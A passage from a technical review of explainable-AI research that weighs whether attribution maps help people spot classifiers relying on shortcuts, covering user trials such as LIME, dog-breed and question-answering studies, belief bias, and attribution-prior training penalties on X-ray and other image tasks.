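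Users of LRP could object to the default settings. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues, including several of LRP's developers, had already proposed restructuring networks before applying LRP and searching for better settings. Clark and colleagues reply that such a search needs pictures with the right answer already marked, and that tuning a method to highlight what people expect makes it less able to reveal anything unexpected. They used the same settings for LRP-αβ as the horse study, so their criticism applies directly to the way that study used it, even if better settings exist.

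Removing the copyright tag changed the classification, so the horse classifier did rely on the tag. But the experiment with cats and dogs suggests that LRP could also have highlighted the tag in a classifier that had learned to ignore it.

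## Whether people can judge a model by its maps

A map that reveals a fault helps only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Researchers study this by showing people models of known quality and asking which ones they would trust. Suspicion of faulty models isn't enough, because people who reject every model will catch every fault. What matters is the difference

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{sound model}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{faulty model}),$$

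and whether it is larger for people who see maps than for people who see only the model's predictions. That comparison needs four acceptance rates, and most trials measured only some of them.

### Early trials that favoured maps

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, but it relied partly on words that had nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers trained a second classifier after manually removing many of the words that would not generalise. It was less accurate on the test posts, at 88.6%, so a developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the first classifier. But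 on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the second classifier reached 69.0% accuracy, against 57.3% for the first.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. For each of six posts, they saw up to six words that each classifier had relied on. They then picked the classifier they expected to do best in the real world. The trial had four versions with 100 people each, in which the explanations came from either LIME or a simpler method and the posts were either random or chosen to be informative. People were good at picking the cleaned classifier in every version, and did best with LIME and the chosen posts.

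The choice of posts matters because nobody has time to read thousands of explanations. Let $w_{ij}$ be the LIME weight of word $j$ in post $i$. The software gives each word an overall importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |w_{ij}|}$$

and looks for the small set of posts whose explanations together cover the most importance. Each word counts only once. If one explanation already shows "Posting" and "Host", another post with the same two words adds nothing.

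Workers could also repair the original classifier. Ten people marked words it should ignore, and the researchers retrained it separately for each person. Five new people then examined each result, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and accuracy on the web pages rose. People also agreed on many of the words to remove. With the chosen posts, they removed about 200 words on average, and 174 of those words were each selected by at least half of the users.

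These results show that people can recognise irrelevant words, but the choice between the two classifiers was an easy test of whether plausibility is a good guide to the better one. The researchers made the better classifier by removing words that looked irrelevant to a person, so it was almost certain to look more plausible. No participant had to reject a classifier that used sensible words but generalised badly. The study also had no group that chose without explanations.

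The wolf-and-husky trial tested whether explanations help people recognise a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME maps of the same pictures.

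Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The maps clearly showed the students what the classifier used. The drop in trust is weaker evidence that maps help people judge a model, because the students never judged a sound classifier. Some may have become more suspicious just because the researchers showed them the same pictures and asked the same questions again.

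### Rating a model that uses a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues included a sound model in their 2020 trial, in which 54 people acted as quality testers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had experience with machine learning. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The shortcut model had learned from pictures that showed each breed against its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

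| Map | Sound model, median | Shortcut model, median | Sound model, mean | Shortcut model, mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People rated the sound model well above the shortcut model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but they rated the shortcut model slightly higher on average when they saw Integrated Gradients maps.

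Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions. This conclusion fits the other faults well. When a model had random weights in its top layer or had learned from random labels, people rejected it because they saw wrong breeds. But participants judged the shortcut model on pictures with the backgrounds it had learned, so its predictions were probably mostly right. For each kind of map, a majority said that the shortcut model's map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet participants rejected this model less firmly than the others.

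The maps may have helped people less than the table suggests, because no group rated the models without maps. The researchers had replaced the backgrounds in the shortcut pictures, and a Chihuahua against a blue sky might look suspicious even without a map.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a group that saw only predictions. The other groups saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, or the most influential training pictures. Of the 200 people recruited, about half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some were told that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

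| Explanation | Not told: sound model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: sound model | Told: shortcut model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers judged each method by whether people rejected the shortcut model. Only TCAV worked, and only for people who knew about the signal. The researchers say this success applies only to visible signals, such as a tag.

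SmoothGrad looks better if we compare the ratings of the two models. People who saw its maps rated the sound model one point higher than the shortcut model, whether or not they knew about the signal. TCAV produced the same gap. People without explanations rated the shortcut model at least as high as the sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, so the methods may differ even though the gaps are equal. But the results suggest that maps made people less sure of the faulty model without convincing them it was faulty. The trial did not measure whether unsure testers would investigate further or let the model through.

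### When the worse model also looks reasonable

In the newsgroup trial, the worse classifier relied on obviously irrelevant words. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) tested what happens when the difference between models is less obvious. Its models answered questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The best one was a version of BERT, a widely used language model. A smaller, medium-quality model learned from the same data, but its F1 score, which here measures overlap with the correct answers, was about 20 points lower. The worst model answered with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word, regardless of what the question meant.

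The researchers showed 48 Mechanical Turk workers the ten most important words for two models side by side. The workers picked the better model this often:

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best against worst | 89% | 95% |
| Best against medium | 85% | 52% |

The two methods did not differ significantly in the easy comparison, but in the harder one, people who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. A trial with only the easy comparison would have made Integrated Gradients look at least as good as the gradient.

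When workers explained why the worse model would fail, half of the comments about Integrated Gradients in the harder comparison called the highlighted words irrelevant, compared with about 15% for gradients. The trial measured only which method helped these workers, and González and colleagues leave open whether Integrated Gradients described the models more faithfully. If it did, an expert might learn something from words that a layperson finds irrelevant.

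*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) asked people with machine-learning experience to choose between two image networks, one that had learned to detect buses and trains and one that had learned from wrong labels and in effect detected cars. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions and confidence. They then judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures, and chose which one to deploy in three situations.

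Some participants saw maps with the examples only, and others saw maps with the new pictures too. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the researchers tested "oracle" maps, which they made with simple rules so that the difference between the two networks' maps always indicated the right answer. Participants without maps were right 67.8% of the time.

| Map | With the examples only | With the new pictures too |
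| --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these figures differed significantly from 67.8% after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the trial was very small, with 42 people spread over seven conditions. The oracle's best result was 68 correct answers out of 90, compared with 61 for the 67.8% figure. The published margins of error are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 21. That range is probably too narrow, because the margins match a calculation that treats all 90 answers as independent, although only six people gave them.

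The trial therefore can't rule out a useful benefit. The result closest to significance was a harmful one, the fall to 48.9% with SmoothGrad. Its p-value was 0.010, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0083.

It is still surprising that maps designed to reveal the answer did not help more. The participants' written comments suggest that a map can contain the right answer and still fail if viewers have to guess how to read it. The rules behind the oracle maps were simple, but people interpreted the maps in very different ways. One participant thought that a network looked for "long horizontal smears".

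### Predicting what a model will do

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to predict a model's output, as González and colleagues did with 123 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers read a question and a passage, guessed which words the model would select, and then saw its answer before the next question. The researchers dropped each worker's first 15 questions as practice. The table shows how often the workers predicted the model's answer.

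| Explanation | Best model | Worst model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Gradient | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Without maps, workers who faced the worst model gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. They kept answering the question themselves even after seeing many of the model's mistakes. Workers with maps adjusted to the model's strange rule. This comparison with people who had no maps shows the clearest benefit of maps in any of these trials.

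However, the maps may have helped participants partly by showing them where to look in the passage. They highlighted the words that mattered most for where the model's answer began and ended, and those words could include the answer itself. When predicting the best model, workers without maps found the correct answer only 46% of the time, while those with maps found it 81 to 88% of the time. A developer gains little from using a map to guess an output the model has already produced. The useful skill is predicting what the model will do with an input that nobody has run.

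Im and colleagues tested something closer to that skill. They asked participants whether the bus-and-train network would change its prediction after blurring of a rectangle 60% as wide and as high as the picture. Participants without maps were right 56.9% of the time. Those with maps scored between 54.2% and 68.1%, again without a significant difference.

The maps may even have distracted people from a simple pattern. Blurring a picture did not change the network's prediction if the network had found no bus or train in the original. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this when describing the network, compared with only 3 of the 24 who had seen SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. One person who had seen Grad-CAM maps wrote that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

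The paper's summary says that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately. This claim rests on the task of choosing between two networks, where 5 of 12 people with oracle maps noticed how the networks differed on cars, against 1 of 6 without maps. Chance could easily produce that difference. With SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, 3 of 24 people noticed it. Real attribution maps did not improve the descriptions in either task.

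Other trials have given mixed results. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but helped them little in predicting its output for new pictures. Im and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which LIME gave a significant improvement, although one of the study's tasks was an artificial problem with only two variables.

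### Why people take agreement for correctness

In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits prior beliefs instead of by its logic. González and colleagues give an example from earlier research. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People call this argument invalid more often than the logically identical argument about cats.

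Someone who looks at a heatmap can make a similar mistake. They expect the evidence to be in a certain place, see that the map highlights it, and conclude that the model works properly. But the conclusion depends on how often a faulty model would produce the same map. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{plausible map})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{plausible map})} = \frac{P(\text{plausible map} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{plausible map} \mid \text{faulty})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{faulty})}.$$

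Suppose that 90% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones have plausible maps, and that the two kinds are equally common. A plausible map then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to only 53%. A viewer who has never seen faulty models' maps cannot know the 80% figure and may assume that it is close to zero.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how readily people believe predictions that come with an explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map of the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so the workers had to use the map. The workers believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On photographs of everyday things, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Three other kinds of explanation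 also led people to believe more than half of the wrong predictions about birds.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish it because there was no group without explanations. Without species names or maps, participants would have had nothing relevant to judge. People may simply assume that a computer is usually right. Participants' confidence was also almost unrelated to how well the heatmap covered the object, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that people trust any map that highlights the right object.

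In a second task, people compared maps for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 71.2% of the time when the model's own prediction was correct and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. On those same wrong predictions, people who tried to pick the species the model had predicted were right 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave people some idea of what the model had predicted but almost no help in noticing that the prediction was wrong.

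People also said they would give up some accuracy to get explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. The question was hypothetical, but the researchers in the breast-tissue study made a similar trade in practice. If explanations do not help people catch errors, people who make this trade lose accuracy and gain only a feeling of understanding. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they learned how they had done on the tasks.

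### Laypeople and developers

Mechanical Turk workers may be more prone to belief bias than developers. González and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure makes people rely more on prior beliefs, and these workers earn more per hour if they work quickly. Emotionally neutral material, such as Wikipedia passages, has a similar effect. A developer responsible for a medical classifier has more time and a stronger reason to check.

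However, the trials provide little evidence that experience with machine learning solves the problem. Most participants in the 2020 dog-breed study had such experience, but they were still unsure about the shortcut model. All participants in the study by Im and colleagues had it too, and the maps did not significantly help them. The graduate students in the wolf trial did well, but nearly half had suspected that the model was using the snow before they saw a map.

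Knowledge of the subject may matter more for recognising a shortcut. Anyone with a basic knowledge of religion can see that "Host" in a post's header is not evidence of atheism, but few people could say which marks identify a bird's species. A developer may be just as unsure which part of an X-ray matters. A radiologist would know, but might not know that some attribution methods trace the outlines of objects regardless of what the network has learned. None of these trials tested doctors on medical images.

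Adebayo and colleagues suggest that participants in the 2020 study relied on predictions because they could recognise the dogs themselves. People who can't tell whether a prediction is right may depend more on the map. Maps would then have more influence in unfamiliar tasks, where viewers are also least able to notice that a map is misleading.

The trials also had experienced participants judge a model from only a handful of fixed maps. In their jobs, developers can usually compute more maps, look through the training data, edit a picture and run the model again. The trials may therefore underestimate what a careful developer could do with maps as a starting point.

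### Testing an interpretation before trusting it

Semantic match is a proposed remedy for confirmation bias. The idea is to treat the interpretation of a map as a hypothesis and test it on many inputs. A developer might see a map that highlights a corner of an X-ray and think that it indicates the hospital's tag. Let $H(x)$ mean that picture $x$ has a tag in that corner, and let $E(x)$ mean that its map resembles the first one. If the interpretation is right, the two should go together, so both

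$$P(H \mid E) \quad \text{and} \quad P(E \mid H)$$

should be close to 1.

Suppose 50 pictures have maps like the first one, but only 20 of them contain a tag. Then $P(H \mid E)$ is 0.4, and the highlighted corner must often mean something else, perhaps the edge of the X-ray plate. A person who looked only at the 20 tagged pictures would find the explanation convincing every time, but the test also includes the other 30. The developer must also state in advance what would count against the interpretation, which is hard to do honestly after seeing the maps.

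The test only compares maps with what is in the pictures, so a method that highlights every tag would pass even if the network does not use tags. To find out whether the network uses a tag, the developer still has to remove it from the picture and run the network again.

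## Whether models with sensible maps generalise better

Even when a developer reads maps well, choosing the model with the most sensible ones helps only if such models also do better on new data. Researchers have tested this by comparing many models' maps with regions marked by people, then checking whether the models with the closest match also predict best. Some found a strong link and others found none.

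### The case for choosing by maps

Developers often have to choose from a Rashomon set, a group of models that score about equally well on ordinary tests. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that a large set may include models that rely more on features people trust. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) treats this variety as a reason to select from many models instead of accepting the one an algorithm returns. In *Position*, Biecek and Samek (2024) list compatibility with domain knowledge among the criteria for this choice.

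A simple argument supports them. Let $o$ be the part of the input that people consider relevant, such as the lungs in an X-ray, and let $b$ be the rest. If a model ignores $b$, its output is some function $g(o)$ and its expected error is

$$E[\ell(g(o), y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $y$ the label. This depends only on how often each combination of $o$ and $y$ occurs. If another hospital's pictures differ only in $b$, for example because they carry a different tag, the error stays exactly the same. A model that uses $b$ has no such guarantee. The argument fails if the map is unfaithful, or if the new pictures also differ inside the relevant region.

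### Seven networks on birds and trees

*Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality* (Jia, Frank and colleagues, 2021) examines the link between accuracy and map quality on two sets of photographs. One contains 11,788 pictures of 200 kinds of bird, with a box around each bird. The other contains 534 pictures, some of which show a kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and experts marked the tree's pixels. The researchers trained seven well-known image networks on each set. They scored each map by its AUC for separating pixels inside the marked region from those outside it.

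The table shows the correlation between a network's test accuracy and the average score of its maps. Recalculating the bird correlations from the published figures without AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the seven networks, gives the last column. (The method that Jia and colleagues call BackPropagation appears to be Guided Backpropagation.)

| Attribution method | Trees | Birds | Birds, without AlexNet |
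| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

On the birds, the correlation that Jia and colleagues call strong depends almost entirely on AlexNet, which was right 49.5% of the time, while the other networks ranged from 61.4% to 76.5%. A network that has barely learned to recognise birds may well have poor maps, but a developer could reject it on its accuracy alone. On the trees, the best network got only six more of the 108 test pictures right than the worst, so chance could easily have changed their order. With seven networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.754 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and only one of the eight original correlations does.

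They also saved every network after each of 50 training rounds. Accuracy and map quality rose together for every network and method, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.97. This is weak support for choosing by maps, because anything else that changes steadily during training would also correlate with accuracy. The result also doesn't help a developer choose between two finished networks.

The most practical experiment used the maps to select a model. Jia and colleagues gave each saved version of a network the score

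$$\alpha \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{map quality},$$

and measured both parts on a small validation set of about 53 tree pictures. They kept the version with the best score and tested it on about 374 other pictures, repeating the procedure for ten random splits. Choosing by maps alone ($\alpha = 0$) gave lower test accuracy than choosing by accuracy alone ($\alpha = 1$) for six of the seven networks, by up to 5.3 percentage points. Combining the two helped slightly. With the best $\alpha$ for each network, the gain was at most 0.88 points, and for SqueezeNet no value helped. But a developer can't pick $\alpha$ by looking at the test results. If we fix it at 0.7 for every network, the average gain is 0.25 points, or about one test picture.

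That small gain may still be real. With so few validation pictures, many versions of a network probably tie on accuracy, and map quality is a reasonable way to break ties. But the new pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the experiment did not test whether maps help when a shortcut stops working.

The Python library teex already supports this kind of selection. Its demonstration for users, *Leveraging explanation quality for model selection*, applies the same score to photographs of two cat breeds and two dog breeds. The correlation between map quality alone and test accuracy was 0.91 for one network, −0.33 for another and −0.02 for a third. The network with the negative correlation of −0.33 had almost perfect test accuracy after every round of training, so there was hardly any variation in accuracy to predict.

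### From planted shortcuts to 195 networks

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, averaged the agreement between maps and marked regions over whole datasets, so that a developer could compare models without looking at maps one by one. They used two measures. The Pointing Game records how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the marked region. Intersection over union (IoU) compares the region $A$ with the set $B$ of strongly highlighted pixels:

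$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

It equals 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they don't overlap.

Both measures worked well when the shortcut was separate from the object being classified. Bang and colleagues added a coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures where the square's colour indicated the digit and another on pictures where the colour was random. Both classified at least 98% of the test pictures correctly when the colour matched the digit, but the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1% when the colours were random. The maps distinguished the two networks without the random-colour test. The top pixel was on the digit in 4.8% of pictures for the network that used colour and in 69.9% for the other.

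The same approach exposed a network that judged smiles in portraits by hair colour. It was 93.6% accurate on data with the usual link between hair and smiling and 66.2% accurate on balanced data. Its top pixel was never on the mouth. But the network trained on balanced data had its top pixel there only 26.3% of the time, so a developer who saw only that figure might have rejected a sound network. Three further networks, all 92–93% accurate, differed just as much in the parts of the face they relied on. One relied mostly on the mouth, another on the nose and a third on both, and none of these choices is obviously wrong.

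Bang and colleagues then scored the maps of 195 networks trained on ImageNet. Some accurate networks had poor maps, and some less accurate ones had good maps. To test how well the networks' learning carried over to other pictures, they fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activations, using one example of each class in CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs. They found no correlation between the quality of a network's ImageNet maps and its accuracy on this task. But a network that had learned to rely on backgrounds in ImageNet could still do well on this test, because a CIFAR-100 picture usually contains one object and little background.

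### Penalties for looking in the wrong place

These networks only happened to differ in their maps. A more direct test is to change the maps on purpose and see whether performance changes too. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues did this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), using attribution priors, which are training penalties that push a model's attributions into a region chosen by people. Their results led them to doubt the common assumption they had started with, that sensible maps indicate a sound model.

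Let $m_i$ be 1 for pixels inside the chosen region and 0 outside. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus $\lambda P$, where $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises the gradient outside the region. For two classes with probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, the penalty is

$$P_{\text{RRR}} = \sum_i \left[ (1 - m_i) \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \big( \log p_0 + \log p_1 \big) \right]^2.$$

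(Viviano and colleagues print the square inside the derivative, which would allow negative penalties and is probably a slip.)

GradMask uses the scores $z_0$ and $z_1$ from which the network calculates the probabilities:

$$P_{\text{GradMask}} = \left\| (1 - m) \odot \frac{\partial |z_0 - z_1|}{\partial x} \right\|_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The two penalties differ most when the network is unsure. Writing $z = z_1 - z_0$, the gradient in RRR works out as

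$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \big( \log p_0 + \log p_1 \big) = (1 - 2 p_1) \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the network gives each class a probability of 50%, the factor $1 - 2p_1$ is zero, so RRR imposes no penalty, however strongly $z$ depends on the background. GradMask does not have this factor.

Viviano and colleagues' own method, activation difference (ActDiff), doesn't use attributions. It shuffles the pixels outside the region to make a scrambled picture $\tilde{x}$, and penalises any resulting change in the activations $h$ near the end of the network:

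$$P_{\text{ActDiff}} = \| h(\tilde{x}) - h(x) \|_2.$$

If the network doesn't use the background, shuffling it changes nothing and the penalty is zero. But shuffling preserves the background's average brightness, so a network that relies on that average could also avoid the penalty.

The researchers compared these penalties with two other approaches. In adversarial training, a second network learns to detect from the first network's activations whether the background was scrambled, and the first learns to prevent this. In masked training, an ordinary network is trained only on scrambled pictures but is tested on normal ones.

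### Crosses and chest X-rays

The researchers first built a task with a shortcut in a known place. Each picture contained one or two crosses, and the network had to determine how many. During training, a small box appeared in one bottom corner if there was one cross and in the other if there were two. The rule was reversed in the validation and test pictures, so a network that relied on the box would get everything wrong and have an AUC of 0.

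Ordinary networks relied on the box. The penalties and adversarial training moved the attributions away from the box and prevented this reliance, although training with RRR and GradMask was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across all the networks, AUC rose with the overlap between the maps and the crosses.

The X-ray tasks tested whether this also holds for realistic shortcuts. In the site task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection and 90% of the healthy ones from the other, and the researchers reversed these shares for validation and testing. The chosen region was a circle that left out the edges of the picture, where the two collections visibly differed. In the view task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient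 from front to back or back to front. The chosen region was one or more boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

The researchers trained ten networks with each method, all with the same 18-layer design but different random starting points. The table gives average results on the test pictures, with the IoU calculated from Integrated Gradients maps.

| Training | Site: AUC | Site: IoU | View: AUC | View: IoU |
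| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the view task, ActDiff had the best AUC and the least plausible maps, while GradMask had some of the most plausible maps and an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. In the site task, masked training had the best AUC, though its maps overlapped the circle much less than those from ActDiff or GradMask. Across individual networks, neither X-ray task showed the positive correlation that Viviano and colleagues had seen with the crosses.

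The site results are less negative than that summary suggests. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap, and the correlation between average AUC and average overlap is about 0.49. That is close to the weakest correlation that Jia and colleagues call strong, though six averages are too few to establish a link. For the view task, the correlation is about −0.12. GradMask did no better than guessing in that task, but this was still an improvement, because ordinary training had left the networks at 0.20, far worse than guessing.

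The overlap (IoU) scores are also hard to interpret. Viviano and colleagues kept as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the region contained, so a random map would score about 0.33 if the region covered half the picture. In the site task, a high IoU shows that the map avoids the edges, but not that it highlights the heart.

We also can't credit the penalty with ActDiff's improvement in the view task. In an appendix, the researchers let their automated search try much smaller values of $\lambda$, and it selected about $10^{-12}$. A penalty that small should have no effect, but the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than with the full penalty. The researchers suspect that even tiny values of $\lambda$ have a strong effect on this dataset because the marked regions are small. A more likely cause is some other part of the set-up, such as the learning rate (the size of the training steps), which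 was hundreds of times smaller than in ordinary training. These networks still generalised better than the ordinary ones, despite less plausible maps.

Maps did carry some information about the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on data in which disease was unrelated to site or view. In the site task, these networks had an average AUC of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.42, compared with 0.70 and 0.33 for those trained with the shortcut. In the view task, the figures were 0.76 and 0.10, compared with 0.20 and 0.05. The test pictures also differed, so the shortcut may not explain all of the difference. But the comparison suggests that maps can reflect a strong shortcut in the training data even if they don't correctly rank networks trained on the same data.

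Penalising attributions helped little when there was no shortcut to remove. GradMask raised the IoU in the site task from 0.42 to 0.48, but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. In the view task, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60.

The methods also needed data from outside the training distribution, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ using validation pictures in which the shortcut was reversed. When they used validation pictures with the same shortcut as the training set and fixed $\lambda$ at 1, no method exceeded an AUC of 0.43 on the view task's test pictures, although ordinary training had reached 0.92 in validation. A developer who has validation pictures from outside the training distribution can compare candidate models on them without consulting a map.

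### How plausibility and generalisation come apart

A network can fail on new data despite a plausible map if the shortcut lies inside the marked region. Suppose one hospital's X-rays are brighter than another's, including in the lungs, and the training data have the same 90% imbalance as the site task. A network that classifies each patient by the average brightness of the lungs will be right 90% of the time in training. Its gradient is the same for every lung pixel and zero everywhere else, so the map matches the expert's outline perfectly. When the imbalance is reversed, the network is right only 10% of the time.

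This may have happened in the X-ray tasks. In the view task, the average pictures of sick and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so directing a network to the lungs would not have removed the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove shortcuts inside the region the network is directed to. In a simpler example from Bang and colleagues, a network recognises apples only by their colour because every apple in the training data is red. Blur and other signals with no location in the picture cause the same problem.

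The opposite case, in which a network generalises despite an implausible map, occurred in the crosses task. Networks with masked training had never seen the box, so they could not have learned which corner went with which answer. They generalised well, but their maps still highlighted the box. The map need not have been wrong. Suppose the output is

$$f(x) = g(\text{crosses}) + c,$$

where $c$ is what the box adds in either corner. Removing the box would lower the output by $c$, so a faithful map should give it credit. But every picture contains a box, so $c$ raises every score equally and can't change which pictures score higher. The AUC is the same as if the network ignored the box.

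A network can also produce an implausible map because it uses good evidence outside the marked region, such as the cheeks and eyes of a smiling face, or because it relies on a suppressor variable. A penalty that forced the network to ignore either could make it less accurate. Biecek and Samek warn against treating an expert's outline as the only correct explanation, partly because several explanations may be equally valid.

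### Training a network to have better maps

Once training rewards plausible maps, they become weaker evidence that the network uses the right features, because it may have learned to satisfy the penalty in some other way. Let $s$ be 1 if a picture has a tag and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that the tag contributes

$$\min\big(1, \max(0,\, 2s - 0.5)\big)$$

to the output. This function is flat around both 0 and 1, so its gradient is zero for every real picture and a gradient penalty has nothing to correct. But adding the tag still raises the output from 0 to 1.

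Results on the view task hint at this effect. GradMask, which penalises gradients, raised the IoU of gradient maps from 0.10 to 0.17, but Viviano and colleagues found that the IoU of occlusion maps for the same networks was 0.08 with or without GradMask. On the site task, though, GradMask also raised the IoU of occlusion maps, from 0.41 to 0.50.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) studies a different penalty on networks that distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in MRI scans. It penalises Grad-CAM maps that don't change along with the picture when software crops or flips it, and it doesn't use outlines of the tumours. With the penalty, the map's top pixel fell inside the tumour in 36.02% of pictures, up from 27.24%. The share of all attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to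 18.01%.

Tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. When the researchers restored pixels to a blank picture in order of importance, the output rose faster with the penalty (0.78, compared with 0.73 without it), which indicates more faithful maps. When they deleted pixels in the same order, the output fell more slowly with the penalty (0.41, compared with 0.36, where lower is better), which indicates less faithful maps. A third measure, based on removing whole regions, stayed at 0.57. The changes in the first two measures are no larger than the variation between the five groups of patients used for testing, so the study doesn't rule out a gain in faithfulness. It used one dataset, one network design and one random starting point.

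The dataset also shows why better overlap with the tumour isn't enough. Earlier researchers had found that they could predict the kind of tumour from other parts of these scans, for example because of how people had selected the slices. Both networks classified about 95% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but their top pixel was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of those pictures.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, tried to improve both maps and predictions without regions marked by people. Their method, ALIGN, trains a second network to produce a mask $M(x)$ with values between 0 and 1. The mask should keep the parts of the picture that the classifier needs and leave out the rest, so its main training loss is

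$$\Big( f_y\big(x \odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M(x))\big) - 1 \Big)^2,$$

where $f_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. The loss is smallest when the classifier is certain of the right answer from the kept part and gives it no chance from the rest. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier, in turn, learns to predict the label and to make its Grad-CAM map match the mask. The two networks take turns to train.

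Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on four collections of photographs that share five classes. They trained on one collection and tested on each of the others, which gives twelve combinations. ALIGN was the most accurate of the five methods they compared in eight of these, but less accurate than ordinary training in the other four. On average, it gained 1.3 percentage points over ordinary training, with individual results ranging from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6.

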